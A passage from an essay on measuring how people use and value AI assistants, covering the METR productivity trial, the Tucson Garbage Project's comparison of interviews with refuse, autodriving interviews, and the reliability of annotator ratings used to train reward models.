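Even someone with a perfect memory can't recall how long a week of work done with AI would have taken without it, because they never did the work that way. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, addressed this problem by randomly deciding whether programmers could use AI tools on each task. They recruited 16 experienced programmers, who listed real tasks from large software projects they knew well and completed 246 of them. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude models from early 2025.

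Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut the time per task by 24%. Afterward, they estimated that AI had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% longer, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain, but the programmers' estimate is well outside that range.

The measured times were also self-reports. After each task, the programmers recorded how long it had taken. Screen recordings provided a partial check, and Becker and colleagues left a recording out of their detailed analysis if its length differed from the reported time by more than 20%. The trial therefore compares two kinds of self-report from the same people. Overall, they thought AI had made them faster, but their task-by-task records, combined with random assignment, showed that it had made them slower.

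The programmers were good at judging which tasks would take longest. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 when AI was allowed and 0.59 when it wasn't. Becker and colleagues used the forecasts to correct their result, because the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder, judging by how long the programmers had expected them to take without it. The raw averages showed a slowdown of 34%, and adjusting for difficulty reduced it to 19%. The programmers, like the three chatbot users, show that people can rank things well and still misjudge an amount, in this case the effect of AI.

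The slowdown itself applies to the tools of early 2025. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) collected data from 57 programmers with newer tools:

| Programmers | Effect of AI on time per task | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 (16) | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Follow-up, from the original group (10) | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
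| Follow-up, newly recruited (47) | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR considers the newer figures unreliable and probably too low. Some programmers refused to join because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Among those who did join, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. The pay had also fallen from $150 to $50 an hour. Tasks had become harder to time because programmers often worked on something else while an AI agent ran. Based on its conversations with participants, METR thinks AI was probably speeding programmers up more by early 2026 than a year before.

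These programmers' refusal to work without AI is observed behavior and good evidence of what they wanted. But it also removed from the experiment the people and tasks for which AI probably saved the most time, so METR could learn less about AI's effect on their work as their preference for it grew.

In another survey, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about speed and value separately. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording. Both answers can be true, since a researcher may use AI to build an interactive dashboard much faster than usual even though it adds little to the project.

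METR looked closely at seven people who gave at least two value estimates of tenfold or more. It could examine the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. METR's employees reported smaller gains than any other group. Knowing about the 2025 trial may have made them more accurate or too cautious.

### What a corrected fact does to a judgment

These comparisons give a developer good reason to rely on logs rather than memory to measure how much people use something, and to trust diaries more for group averages than for individuals. They don't show how accurate people's evaluations are, because evaluations can't be checked against a log.

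METR's survey had no outside measure for checking people's answers about value. METR instead compared the answers with one another and found them broadly consistent, which is evidence of reliability but not of validity. It also asked what people would give up to keep AI tools for a month, and the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary. METR treats that figure as weak evidence, partly because employers get most of the benefit when an employee works faster. It suggests repeating the question with a real chance that respondents lose access.

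People can also keep the same judgment after learning that they had a fact wrong. After the 2025 trial, 69% of the programmers kept using Cursor. Becker and colleagues suggest that some may have been trading speed for ease, and one programmer said that working with AI "felt like less effort." A programmer who liked the tool only for saving time was relying on a mistaken belief, but one who liked it because the work was less tiring could learn about the slowdown and like it just as much. Both might have given it five stars, so a researcher would have to show them the timings and ask again to tell them apart.

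Cheng and colleagues did something close to this when they showed people reports on their chat histories. Many participants were surprised and dissatisfied, and said they intended to ask AI for verdicts less often. The researchers had tried not to push them toward that reaction by asking about the benefits of AI use and never suggesting any harms. But the report divided requests into "Tell me what to think or do" and "Help me work it out myself," and few people would be proud to have most of their requests in the first group. With more neutral labels, some might have been content with the same numbers.

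## Household refuse, photographs and logs in consumer research

Archaeologists in Tucson, Arizona, checked what people said they ate and drank against their garbage decades before researchers could check people's accounts of their AI use against chat histories. William Rathje, a specialist in the ancient Maya at the University of Arizona, founded the Garbage Project in 1973, after two students wrote papers on trash they took from a rich neighborhood and a poor one. *William L. Rathje, Father of Garbology* (Schiffer, 2015) describes how the city brought bags of household garbage to a maintenance yard, where student volunteers sorted, counted and weighed the contents without recording names or addresses.

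Data from household refuse doesn't depend on anyone's memory. *Food waste behavior in an urban population* (1975), an early paper from the project, calls refuse a nonreactive measure of behavior, meaning that measuring it doesn't change what people do. The method was also fairly cheap and took none of the household's time.

### What Tucson households said and threw away

The project tested how accurately people described themselves by comparing interviews with garbage from the same homes, in what it called "front door, back door" studies. In *Just What Can A 19th Century Bottle Tell Us?*, Staski reports on 73 households that answered questions about what they consumed and whose refuse the project collected over five weeks. Of the 33 that said they bought no beer, 21 threw out beer containers.

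| Neighborhood | Said they bought no beer | Of these, threw out beer containers |
|---|---|---|
| Middle-income, Anglo | 10 | 2 |
| Low-income, Mexican-American and Anglo | 12 | 10 |
| Low-income, Mexican-American | 11 | 9 |

The project first concluded that accuracy depended mainly on ethnicity, but that pattern did not hold once Staski counted wine and hard liquor as well as beer. Some households reported drinking more than their refuse indicated, which Staski attributes to recycling. Cans sold to a recycler don't end up in the garbage, so the people who sold them appear to have exaggerated their drinking.

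The 21 households may have answered honestly. The question was about buying beer, and a guest may have brought it, or the person who answered the door may not have known what someone else in the house had bought. But it's hard to believe that these explanations account for two-thirds of the homes that said they bought none.

*From Tikal to Tucson*, a 1981 profile of Rathje, reports a more striking result, but it is weaker evidence. The three neighborhoods that reported the lowest incidence of beer drinking threw out the most beer cans per household. Other social scientists had done the interviews, so answers were matched to refuse by neighborhood, not by household. This pattern could appear even if everyone told the truth. Suppose 20 of 100 households in one neighborhood drink 30 cans of beer a week each, while 60 of 100 in another drink 5 cans each. The first neighborhood has a third as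 many beer-drinking households, but it averages 6 cans per household, compared with 3 in the second.

Errors in what people reported eating tended to make their diets look healthier. According to Schiffer, people underreported candy by 80% and overreported cottage cheese by 311%. If these percentages are relative to the refuse, someone whose garbage indicated 10 ounces of each would have reported about 2 ounces of candy and 41 of cottage cheese. People also underreported regular soda, pastries, chocolate and fats, and overreported fruit and diet soda. Rathje called this the "Lean Cuisine Syndrome." He also found that people overreported cooking with fresh ingredients and underreported buying ready-made food, which he called the "Good Provider Syndrome."

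In Tucson, the direction of the error depended on whether the food was respectable, a pattern that random forgetting would not produce. By contrast, when Parry and colleagues compared reports of media use with logs, average reports were too high about as often as they were too low. Gaps in the refuse don't easily explain the candy figure, because people who eat candy away from home usually throw the wrapper away there too, which would make the underreporting look smaller than it was. The cottage cheese figure is less certain, since some households may have washed the tubs and kept them.

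*Garbage project on recycling behavior* found a similar mismatch when it compared households' interviews with their refuse. People with higher incomes were more likely to say that they recycled newspapers, but their reports did not correlate with what was in their garbage cans. A city that relied on the interviews would have mistakenly aimed its recycling campaign at poorer neighborhoods.

### Asking someone else in the household

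Researchers can get around flattering answers by asking someone with less reason to flatter. *Acute alcohol-related dysfunction as a predictor of employment status*, a study of working-age men in Izhevsk, Russia, collected accounts of each man's drinking from him and from someone who lived with him. The researchers used the other person's account for long drinking bouts, the use of alcohol not meant for drinking, and how often the man behaved badly when drunk. They expected it to be more accurate because these things are easy to see and the observer had less to be ashamed of. They used the man's own report to calculate how much alcohol he drank, since nobody else could keep count of it.

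The researchers assumed that the second account was more accurate and did not test it against an independent record. They cite earlier studies in which the two accounts generally agreed well on drinking patterns and less well on amounts, but this agreement doesn't show which person is right when the accounts differ.

The same division of labor would suit some questions about AI. A partner could report that the late-night user was still typing at two in the morning and was short-tempered at breakfast, but would have little idea whether the conversation had been any good.

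### What a bottle leaves out

Garbage from a shared home seldom shows who consumed what. Ten beer cans could belong to one heavy drinker or to five people who had two each. Researchers also have to guess why people bought something. Phoenix New Times' *King of the Muck Rakers* reports that sorters in Marin County, California, a couple of times found an empty box from an expensive Scotch together with empty bottles of a cheap one. Rathje theorized that hosts served guests the good whisky first and then switched, perhaps pouring the cheap one from the expensive bottle, but the box could also have been a gift.

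The project found a more serious puzzle of this kind in its data on beef. Meat labels show the cut, weight, price and date, so the sorters could estimate how much of the beef a household bought ended up in the trash. Households wasted 9% of it during a national shortage in 1973 and 3% afterward. Rathje suggested that during the shortage people had bought more than usual and tried unfamiliar cuts, which they then couldn't store or cook properly. Few people would have told an interviewer that they wasted a larger share of their beef when it was scarce and expensive, so the refuse provided evidence that interviews probably would have missed. But testing Rathje's explanation would have required asking the households what they had bought and why they threw it out.

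Chat logs have the same gaps. A log can show that a user copied a reply, but not whether they sent it to a client or to a friend as an example of bad writing. If a family shares an account, a developer may mistake a teenager's homework questions and a parent's tax questions for the interests of one person.

### Treating the mismatch as evidence

In *From Tikal to Tucson*, Rathje says the aim was to gather data "in an attempt to understand what the disjunction means." He did not want to use garbage to catch people out. Consumer ethnographers, who spend time with people and watch them shop, cook and eat, likewise compare what they observe with what people tell them, and try to explain the conflicts as well as the agreements. In *Qualitative Methods in the Journal of Marketing Research*, Hill and Fischer name Eric Arnould and Melanie Wallendorf's 1994 article on ethnography for marketers among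 the calls for such methods in that journal.

*Talk Is Cheap* (Jerolmack and Khan, 2014) recounts an older field study of a small Kansas community in the 1950s. Residents told the sociologist Warriner that drinking was wrong, and the town voted to stay dry, although many of them drank moderately at home. Warriner didn't dismiss their statements as lies, because people sincerely wanted public life to follow the rule. A researcher who had only counted bottles would have predicted that the town would vote to allow alcohol.

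Another sociologist, Dean, found that factory workers exaggerated how often they went to union meetings. Dean thought they were unknowingly answering a different question, such as how often they pictured themselves going or how often they ought to go. If so, their answers were poor evidence of attendance but fairly good evidence of what they thought a union member should do. A chatbot user who says "I mostly use it to learn" may be doing the same thing. A developer would be wrong to treat this answer as a usage statistic, but could take it as a clue to what the user hopes to get from the chatbot.

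Dean and a colleague, Whyte, also described a young woman who told an interviewer that she believed in careful budgeting, then went shopping with a friend she felt some rivalry with and bought a dress she couldn't afford. Dean and Whyte thought it was pointless to ask which attitude was the real one, because both the interview and the shopping trip affected what she said or did. The maker of a budgeting app would still have to decide whether the app should help her buy the next dress. Neither record settles that, so the maker would have to show her the budget and the receipt and ask her.

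### The dispute over "Talk Is Cheap"

Jerolmack and Khan use these cases to argue against what they call the attitudinal fallacy, inferring what people do in a situation from what they say about it. They think interviews are useful for purposes such as learning what people hope for and consider right, or reconstructing events that nobody can observe any more. But they argue that researchers who draw conclusions about behavior from interviews should first show that the kind of answer they rely on predicts behavior. Answers about voting do, with a correlation of up to 0.85 between what people say and what they do.

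Some answers differ greatly from behavior, and people may act better or worse than their answers suggest. In the 1930s, Richard LaPiere and a young Chinese couple toured the United States and sought service 251 times at hotels, restaurants and campgrounds. They were turned away once. Six months later, LaPiere asked the same businesses whether they would accept a Chinese guest, and only one said yes. In a study that Pager and Quillian published in 2005, employers behaved worse than their answers suggested. The employers' responses to a description of a hypothetical applicant suggested that 61.7% would call back a black man with a criminal record. When such men applied, the rate was 14.7%.

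LaPiere's comparison isn't quite fair, because the couple arrived with an American professor, whereas the question mentioned only a Chinese guest. Even so, the two studies together show that a developer can't simply adjust answers downward on the assumption that people always make themselves sound kinder than they are.

Defenders of interviews replied the same year. In one reply, summarized by Tavory (2020) in *Interviews and Inference*, Michèle Lamont and Ann Swidler argued that talk is itself a kind of action, and that researchers can't understand people's sense of themselves without the stories they tell. Jerolmack and Khan had already granted that speech is behavior, but they objected that speaking in one way doesn't show that a person will act that way later. *Reassessing the Problem* (Cerulo, 2014) proposed ways to moderate the critique, and *The "Attitudinal Fallacy" Is a Fallacy*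 (2014) argued for using many methods to study culture.

The two sides also disagree about what counts as proof that an answer predicts behavior. Stephen Vaisey, whose work Jerolmack and Khan criticize, found that teenagers' answers to a survey question about how they decide between right and wrong predicted their behavior three years later. His explanation was that people answer fixed-choice questions quickly and by intuition, much as they make everyday decisions. But the later behavior was also self-reported in the same long-running survey. Jerolmack and Khan object that the result may only show that people answer similar questions in similar ways. Someone who wants to be seen as honest could overstate their honesty both times. Vaisey's result would be much stronger if the answers predicted an outside measure of behavior, such as school records.

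Observers' accounts need checking too, because readers of a field study usually have to trust the researcher's notes, just as readers of an interview study have to trust the respondents. *Interrogating Ethnography*, a 2017 book, criticized common practices in the field and suggested how to make them more rigorous. Its author also wrote *Parsing Fact and Perception in Ethnography* (Social Science Space, 2021). Jerolmack and two colleagues devoted most of a section of a 2021 review article to answering the book.

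Jerolmack and Khan's warning is about forecasting behavior, and it applies less when the question is what people endorse. The 14.7% callback rate predicts employers' behavior much better than the 61.7% from the survey, but it doesn't show that employers would defend that behavior. An employer who saw both figures might say that the survey answer was the policy they wanted to follow but hadn't, or might admit that they don't want to hire these applicants. Neither the survey nor the applications could show which response employers would give.

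### Autodriving

Consumer researchers can show people records of their own behavior and interview them about it. Heisley and Levy (1991), in *Autodriving*, did this with photographs and audio recordings. In their example, a researcher photographs a family at dinner and later asks family members in an interview to comment on the pictures. The method is called autodriving because the interviewees' own behavior sets the topics, so they "drive" the conversation.

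One picture might show a father standing by the stove to eat while everyone else sits. An interviewer with prepared questions about dinner would probably never think to ask about that. When shown the picture, the father might say that he is always up and down serving people, his daughter might say that he likes to watch the game from there, and the researcher would learn something from the disagreement.

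The camera may have changed the dinner, so Heisley and Levy encourage people to comment on how the pictures represent them. A mother might say, for example, that the family never uses those plates on ordinary weeknights. The researcher and the family then try to work out an account together, which Heisley and Levy call a negotiated interpretation. The researcher doesn't assume that the photograph is the truth and the mother's comment is an excuse.

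Heisley and Levy conclude that the photographs challenged people by encouraging their need to explain themselves. Autodriving is therefore a good way to collect people's reasons, which refuse can't provide and which the picture-based interviews in CAPTURE-24 were not mainly designed to collect. However, the reasons people give may not be the ones they had at the time.

Diary researchers have also tried other prompts, including audio recordings, location records and objects that participants kept. When participants choose what to record, they can't always explain afterward what a picture or sound clip was meant to capture. A chat transcript is easier to interpret because it includes the user's request in words. But it contains little about the user's situation, such as a deadline or someone waiting for them to come to bed.

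### Showing users their own conversations

A developer could adapt autodriving to an AI assistant as follows. This is an illustration, with invented users and answers.

The developer invites some users to take part and, with their permission, draws a few of each person's conversations at random from the previous week. The selection is random because people who pick their own examples may choose the ones they are proud of. The conversations took place before the invitation, so users did not know that anyone would ask about them, which avoids one of autodriving's problems.

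About a week after each conversation, an interviewer asks the user what they remember of it and then shows them the transcript. The interviewer asks what the user wanted, what they did with the answer, and whether they would want the same again. The interviewer leaves any rating the user gave at the time until the end, so that it doesn't influence the other answers.

| Conversation | In the log | What the user wanted | What they did with the answer | Same again? |
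|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cover letter | 2 requests, 1 copied reply | A draft to work from | Rewrote the opening and sent it | Yes |
| Choosing a laptop | 38 messages in two hours | One recommendation | Bought nothing | No, would rather get three options and stop |
| Medicine for a headache | 1 question, no follow-up | To know if two pills were safe together | Asked a pharmacist anyway | Yes, but with the warning first |

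The laptop conversation is the only one the user wouldn't want repeated, yet it was the week's most successful if judged by the number of messages. In the headache conversation, the user got what they needed and had a sensible reason to check it with someone else, but it looks like a failure in the log because they left after one reply.

Parts of this procedure already exist in Gebreegziabher and colleagues' browser extension and Cheng and colleagues' chat-history reports. The interview adds a question about what the person did with a particular answer.

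### What such interviews cost

Interviews that use records are slow, so samples stay small. *Consumer Behaviour and Food Waste* describes the same tradeoff in studies that observe people handling food at home, usually with interviews as well. These studies cover fewer people than surveys do, but in more depth. Suppose the developer's interviewers discuss 50 long conversations, each with a different user, and users regret 15 of them. The estimated regret rate is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 17% to 43%. This is enough to show that users regret some long conversations, but 50 conversations are far too few to train a reward model or to tell whether regret is more common after conversations about shopping or about health.

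Privacy concerns make the sample smaller and less representative. When the Garbage Project asked families for permission to analyze their garbage and interview them, most didn't mind the analysis, but many objected to the interviews. People apparently find it easier to let a stranger sort their anonymous trash than to answer questions about it. Reading someone's chats with them involves both inspection and questioning, and the chats may include a friend's medical problems or an employer's plans. Participants therefore need to be able to remove conversations before anyone sees them. They will probably remove the embarrassing ones, which may include many of those they regret. The developer could at least record how many conversations people removed and how long these were, without keeping the text.

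The interviewer also affects the answers. A polite user may tell a company's employee that a conversation was useful, but call it a waste of time if the employee seems to disapprove of the 38 messages about laptops. Negotiating an interpretation with the user lets the researcher influence the result, which is useful for understanding a family dinner but risky when the researcher's employer sells the product. An outside interviewer who asks the same neutral questions about short and long conversations would reduce this risk.

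The hardest problem is that people may invent their explanations afterward. Jerolmack and Khan argue that interviews about past actions can reveal only how people justify them. Showing people a transcript doesn't remove this difficulty and may make it worse, because a person who sees their own odd behavior written down will want to make sense of it. The laptop shopper may say they wanted a single recommendation when they had been enjoying the comparison.

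For this reason, asking users what they did is safer than asking what they wanted. The interviewer can compare the cover letter the user sent with the draft. The developer can also test the user's answer about whether they would want the same again. The next time the laptop shopper asks for shopping advice, the assistant could give three options and stop. If the user picks one and is still content a week later, their explanation was useful, whether or not it accurately described that evening. If they ask for a fourth option and keep going until midnight, the interviewer can show them the new transcript.

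## Ratings and comparisons by paid annotators

Interviews are too slow a way to collect data for training a reward model, so developers usually pay annotators to score one answer at a time or choose the better of two. Unlike users with a thumbs-up button, annotators have to respond to every item, even when they have no opinion.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many of these responses don't reflect preferences at all, and that developers should check for this before deciding how to combine the responses. They reanalyzed PRISM, the dataset that Chen and Zheng used, and a second public dataset, PluriHarms. In both, the same person had rated identical or similar items, so their ratings could be compared. Most datasets don't allow this because annotators rarely see an item twice.

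### What the two datasets collected

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk with language models on topics of their choice. Up to four models replied to a person's first message. The person rated each reply by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect," and the program stored the rating as a number from 1 to 100 that the person didn't see. The model with the highest rating then continued the conversation, giving two replies to each new message. The dataset contains 68,371 rated replies.

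Kirk and colleagues preferred scores to comparisons because scores record how strongly people feel and can be converted into rankings, but not the reverse. They accepted that scoring takes more thought and that one person's 70 may not equal another's.

For *PluriHarms* (2026), Li, Mire and colleagues asked 100 people to rate the same 150 prompts for harm from 0 to 100. A question about the weather in Seattle marked the bottom of the scale, and one about trafficking children across borders marked the top. The researchers had a language model write versions of each request, from harmless to dangerous, and selected mostly borderline ones. This makes the dataset good for studying disagreement, but annotators probably disagree less about ordinary requests.

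### Four kinds of response

The idea that people answer questions without having an opinion comes from survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave nearly random answers when interviewers repeated the same political question months later. Ghafouri and colleagues call such a response a non-attitude and distinguish it from three other kinds:

| Kind of response | Example from PRISM | One person's scores | Test |
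|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: no opinion behind the answer | A greeting in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 | Repeat the item later |
| Constructed preference: a judgment formed on the spot | A neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model | 87 and 54 | Reword the item without changing its meaning |
| Measurement artifact: a misread item or misunderstood task | A reply that repeats the user's message word for word | 47 and 1 | Change the order of items; include obvious failures |
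| Genuine preference: a real attitude | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63 and 85 | Repeat and reword the item; compare with related answers and behavior |

Someone might find the reply about Kanye balanced at one moment and evasive the next. Both reactions are sensible, so the two scores carry some information about what the person values. But scores of 10 and 100 for the same greeting are hard to explain by any values.

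Ghafouri and colleagues classified only inconsistent ratings. They identified 44 cases in PRISM in which a person's scores for the same answer, from the same model to the same prompt, differed by at least 15 points. They judged 25 to be non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, 4 measurement artifacts and 1 a genuine preference. A genuine preference should pass the tests, but the one they found, the last example above, was unsettled. Because the sample included only inconsistent ratings, these figures don't show how common each kind is among all ratings.

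The researchers assigned the labels by judging the content, without running a separate test for each kind. They labeled all 18 inconsistent ratings of greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes. They see this as evidence that their categories are meaningful, but it follows almost directly from their view that nobody could have a real preference about such exchanges.

Another possible explanation for some of these cases is that people gave both ratings at the same time. Ghafouri and colleagues describe the ratings as coming from different occasions, but after the first message in a PRISM conversation, people rated two answers from the same model together, and a model can easily produce the same short reply twice. In one case, a user thanked the model for its advice, and the model's reply mentioned investing. The same person probably didn't have that exact exchange in two separate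 conversations. If both copies were on the screen, scores of 100 and 50 may only mean that the person rated one and left the other slider near the middle. Four of the nine published examples include a score of exactly 50. Ratings produced this way would still be bad training data, but they wouldn't show that anyone's opinion changed over time.

The rewording test used PluriHarms, where the researchers found seven pairs of similar prompts and judged three of the pairs equivalent. In one pair, both prompts asked for help pushing a nuclear reactor past its safety systems. One annotator rated the version about overriding "boron control systems" at 100 and the version about "manipulating boron levels" at 0. Across the three equivalent pairs, annotators' two scores were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. Most annotators therefore passed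 the test, even though Li and colleagues had chosen the prompts partly because people found them hard to judge.

### Removing the inconsistent annotators

The PluriHarms paper reports in its summary that filtering out highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by over 13 points on the 100-point scale. The detailed results show smaller effects. The 13 points are the difference between the mean ratings of the more and less consistent halves of the annotators, so dropping the less consistent half would move the overall mean only about half as far.

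The researchers labeled prompts by simulating panels of five annotators and calling a prompt harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. Drawing the panels from only the consistent half of the annotators, rather than from everyone, changed 17 of the 150 labels (11%), and drawing them from the inconsistent half changed 11 (7%). These add up to 28, or about 18.7%, which is probably where the larger figure comes from. Some borderline labels would also change if a developer dropped half of the annotators at random.

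The definition of inconsistency is a more serious problem. For this analysis, the researchers didn't use repeated or reworded items. They sorted prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated this ratio for each person and theme:

inconsistency = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / average variance in random groups of the same person's ratings

A ratio of 0 means the person gave every prompt on the theme the same rating. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent preferences, because the person's ratings vary about as much within the theme as in a random mixture. But prompts on one theme can differ greatly in how dangerous they are.

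Suppose two people each rate five prompts about self-injury and five about office jobs. The first rates every self-injury prompt 90 and every job prompt 10, for a ratio of 0. The second gives 90 to three of the self-injury prompts and two of the job prompts, and 10 to the rest, for a ratio slightly above 1. The second person may have noticed that two of the self-injury prompts asked how to prevent it and two of the job prompts asked for employees' home addresses, which would explain the seemingly inconsistent ratings.

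This might also explain why the less consistent annotators gave lower harm ratings, a strong correlation (−0.65). They may have been less inclined to mark everything on an alarming topic as dangerous. The experiment shows that the choice of annotators changes the labels, but not that the consistent annotators' labels are better. The researchers leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

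### Two consistent people and one word

An annotator can be perfectly consistent and still interpret a question differently from how the developer meant it. Suppose a user's landlord won't return a deposit. Answer A lists the legal steps, and answer B sympathizes and offers to talk it through. A developer asks two annotators ten times each which answer is more helpful, and one always picks A while the other always picks B. Their pooled choices split evenly, which is about what random choices would produce.

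Dana and Eli may disagree about what people in trouble need, or Dana may take "helpful" to mean informative while Eli takes it to mean supportive. If they read the word differently, they might agree completely once the developer asked separately which answer was more informative and which was kinder. The developer should rewrite the question if that is the only difference, but could train the assistant to adapt to each user if their values differ.

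Repeating the question can't distinguish these possibilities, because Dana and Eli would give the same answers again. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing annotators about how they interpret the criteria. They also suggest differential item functioning, a statistical method for finding questions that two groups answer differently even though their members are alike on what the questions are meant to measure.

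### Scores against comparisons

The format of a question can change the answer. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed that people may choose one gamble over another and then put a higher price on the one they turned down.

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, looked for similar conflicts in judgments of AI answers. Annotators scored answers one at a time from 1 to 7 and, separately, compared them in pairs, with ties allowed. For 500 pairs judged by people, the two formats disagreed about 60% of the time, but most of these disagreements involved a tie:

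| Scores and comparisons | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same result | 40.6% |
| Tie by score, winner by comparison | 27.5% |
| Winner by score, tie by comparison | 17.5% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

When scores and comparisons both produced a winner, the winners differed about a third of the time. Much of this may be ordinary disagreement between people. Bansal and colleagues also checked one annotator's comparisons against the majority view of three others, giving half credit when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Scores and comparisons agree 63.1% of the time by the same measure. Changing the format may therefore add little to the disagreement within one format.

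The format had a clearer effect when people judged finished systems. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores and another on comparisons, both supplied by GPT-3.5-Turbo. They used each reward model to pick the best of 64 answers from a small language model, then had people judge the winners against answers from a reference model. The table shows how many percentage points each reward model added to the small model's win rate:

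| How people judged the answers | Reward model trained on scores | Reward model trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| By comparing | 5.3 | 11.2 |
| By scoring | 5.0 | 4.3 |

A developer would conclude that comparison data worked twice as well if they tested only with comparisons, but would see almost no difference if they tested only with scores.

Comparisons can reveal differences that scores miss, which helps only if those differences matter. *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (2025) cites evidence that human assessors agree more often when they compare documents than when they score them. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) tested AI judges of recorded speech. One judge gave recordings the same score with and without added silence about 85% of the time, but when comparing the two versions, it chose the one with added silence only 7% of the time. Another judge didn't score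 louder recordings higher, but chose them 59% of the time in comparisons, even though loudness doesn't make speech better.

*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found the same weakness in AI judges of text. Researchers told the judges to consider only whether an answer followed instructions, but assertive, wordy or flattering answers still swayed their comparisons much more than their scores. Human annotators may react differently, but a developer who uses comparisons has more reason to check that answers aren't winning simply because they are longer.

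### Changing the question in a driving game

Even with the format fixed, a comparison can mean several things. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues studied this with a simple game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. (Training on human preferences is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.) A vehicle loses 1 point per move and gains 1 for each coin and 50 for reaching its destination. Participants learned these values, then looked at pairs of short paths and said which they preferred.

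Suppose one path spends three moves collecting two coins and ends six moves from the destination, while another spends three moves on the shortest route and ends two moves away. The first path has the higher score so far, at −1 compared with −3. But once both vehicles reach the destination, the first will have 43 points and the second 45. Someone who prefers the first path may be counting points so far, while someone who prefers the second may be judging the quality of the decisions. A learning algorithm has to assume one or the other, and most assume that people count points so far.

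The researchers tried three ways of getting people to use a particular standard, each time comparing them with a control group:

| Change to the task | People per group | Effect on answers |
|---|---|---|
| Display each path's points so far, or how far its decisions fell short of the best | 39 to 43 | Moved toward whichever was displayed |
| Train people to calculate one of these | 10 | Moved toward whichever they had learned |
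| Ask "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" | 9 | Moved toward points so far |
| Ask "Which path reflects better decision-making?" | 9 | Moved slightly toward good decisions, possibly by chance |

Displaying the numbers wouldn't work outside an experiment, because a developer who already knew them would have nothing to learn from annotators. Training and rewording are practical, but their effects are less predictable. When people trained in one game moved on to a second, only the training in counting points still had a significant effect on their answers. The researchers suspect that calculating the quality of decisions had tired people. In a version of the game with random tunnels, a question meant to draw attention to a path's endpoint significantly shifted people toward judging decisions instead.

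The groups were small, and a driving game is much simpler than a conversation. But the researchers assigned people to groups at random and taught everyone the same point values, so the changes in their answers came from the task, not from what they were trying to achieve. An annotator asked "Which reply is better?" has a similar choice, and may judge how enjoyable a reply is now or how well it serves the user later.

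Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recommend training annotators and wording questions so that answers match the algorithm's assumption. But in one of their own results, people trained to count points gave answers that fitted the assumption better than the control group's did, and the rewards the algorithm learned from those answers led to worse driving. A good fit with the assumption is therefore not enough to show that the algorithm has learned the right goal.

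Outsiders can seldom check how companies handle these choices. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) treat annotation as a kind of survey. They studied OpenAI's public documents from 2017 onward and concluded that companies disclose too little for outsiders to judge how well their systems reflect differing views.

### When modeling the probability is enough

Defenders of current practice can reply that a choice doesn't have to be stable to be informative. If someone picks A over B in 75% of contexts, the Bradley–Terry formula turns this into a reward gap of 1.1 in A's favor, which the reward model learns as a weak preference. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this is often the right way to treat constructed preferences. Even pure guessing does limited damage to comparisons. Guesses split about evenly and pull the gap toward zero, so the developer mainly needs more data.

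The reply fails when something other than answer quality consistently leads annotators to favor one answer. If annotators pick A 75% of the time because it is longer, the gap is still 1.1, and the assistant learns to write longer answers. Hiring more annotators doesn't solve this. In PluriHarms, the average harm rating was 80 for one wording of the reactor request and 65 for the other, so the effect of the wording remained after averaging over about 90 people.

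A developer can correct for a known influence, such as which answer appears first, by varying it and including it in the statistical model. But many datasets contain only one choice per pair of answers, made under one wording and one layout. A developer can't tell from such data whether a choice reflects a weak preference or a reaction to the layout.

Errors also do more harm if they are concentrated among close pairs. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models on a public set of comparisons after reversing 30% of the labels. Reversing the closest pairs nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the clearest pairs left it largely intact. With the closest pairs reversed, the smaller of the two reward models changed its preference on 40% of pairs, compared with 44% when half of all labels were reversed at random. This is a harsh test, because an annotator who can't decide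 should pick the worse answer only about half the time. Milder damage is easy to miss, because developers usually check the reward model's accuracy, which fell by less than one percentage point when a random 10% of labels were reversed.

Asking annotators to explain their choices is a poor safeguard, because a fluent explanation is weak evidence that the person held the preference before being asked. Wu had 50 people choose between AI answers and then justify their choices. In 200 cases, the page secretly presented the answer they had rejected as their choice, and they failed to notice 91% of the time. One person chose an answer saying that Lucifer's name "morning star" comes from the planet Venus, then praised the other answer, which called Lucifer itself a planet, as "specific and accurate." The original choices weren't necessarily arbitrary, since the page no longer showed the two answers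 side by side, and some people gave reasons that fitted their real choice.

Repeating some items is a better check and costs little. In an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, five annotators each rate 2,000 items at 50 cents an item, and repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. The repeats should come at least 20 items after the originals, and in a different session if possible, so that annotators don't just remember their first answers. Repeats would reveal which annotators are guessing, but Dana and Eli would both pass, because each would answer every repeated item the same way as before.

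## Written instructions compared with past choices

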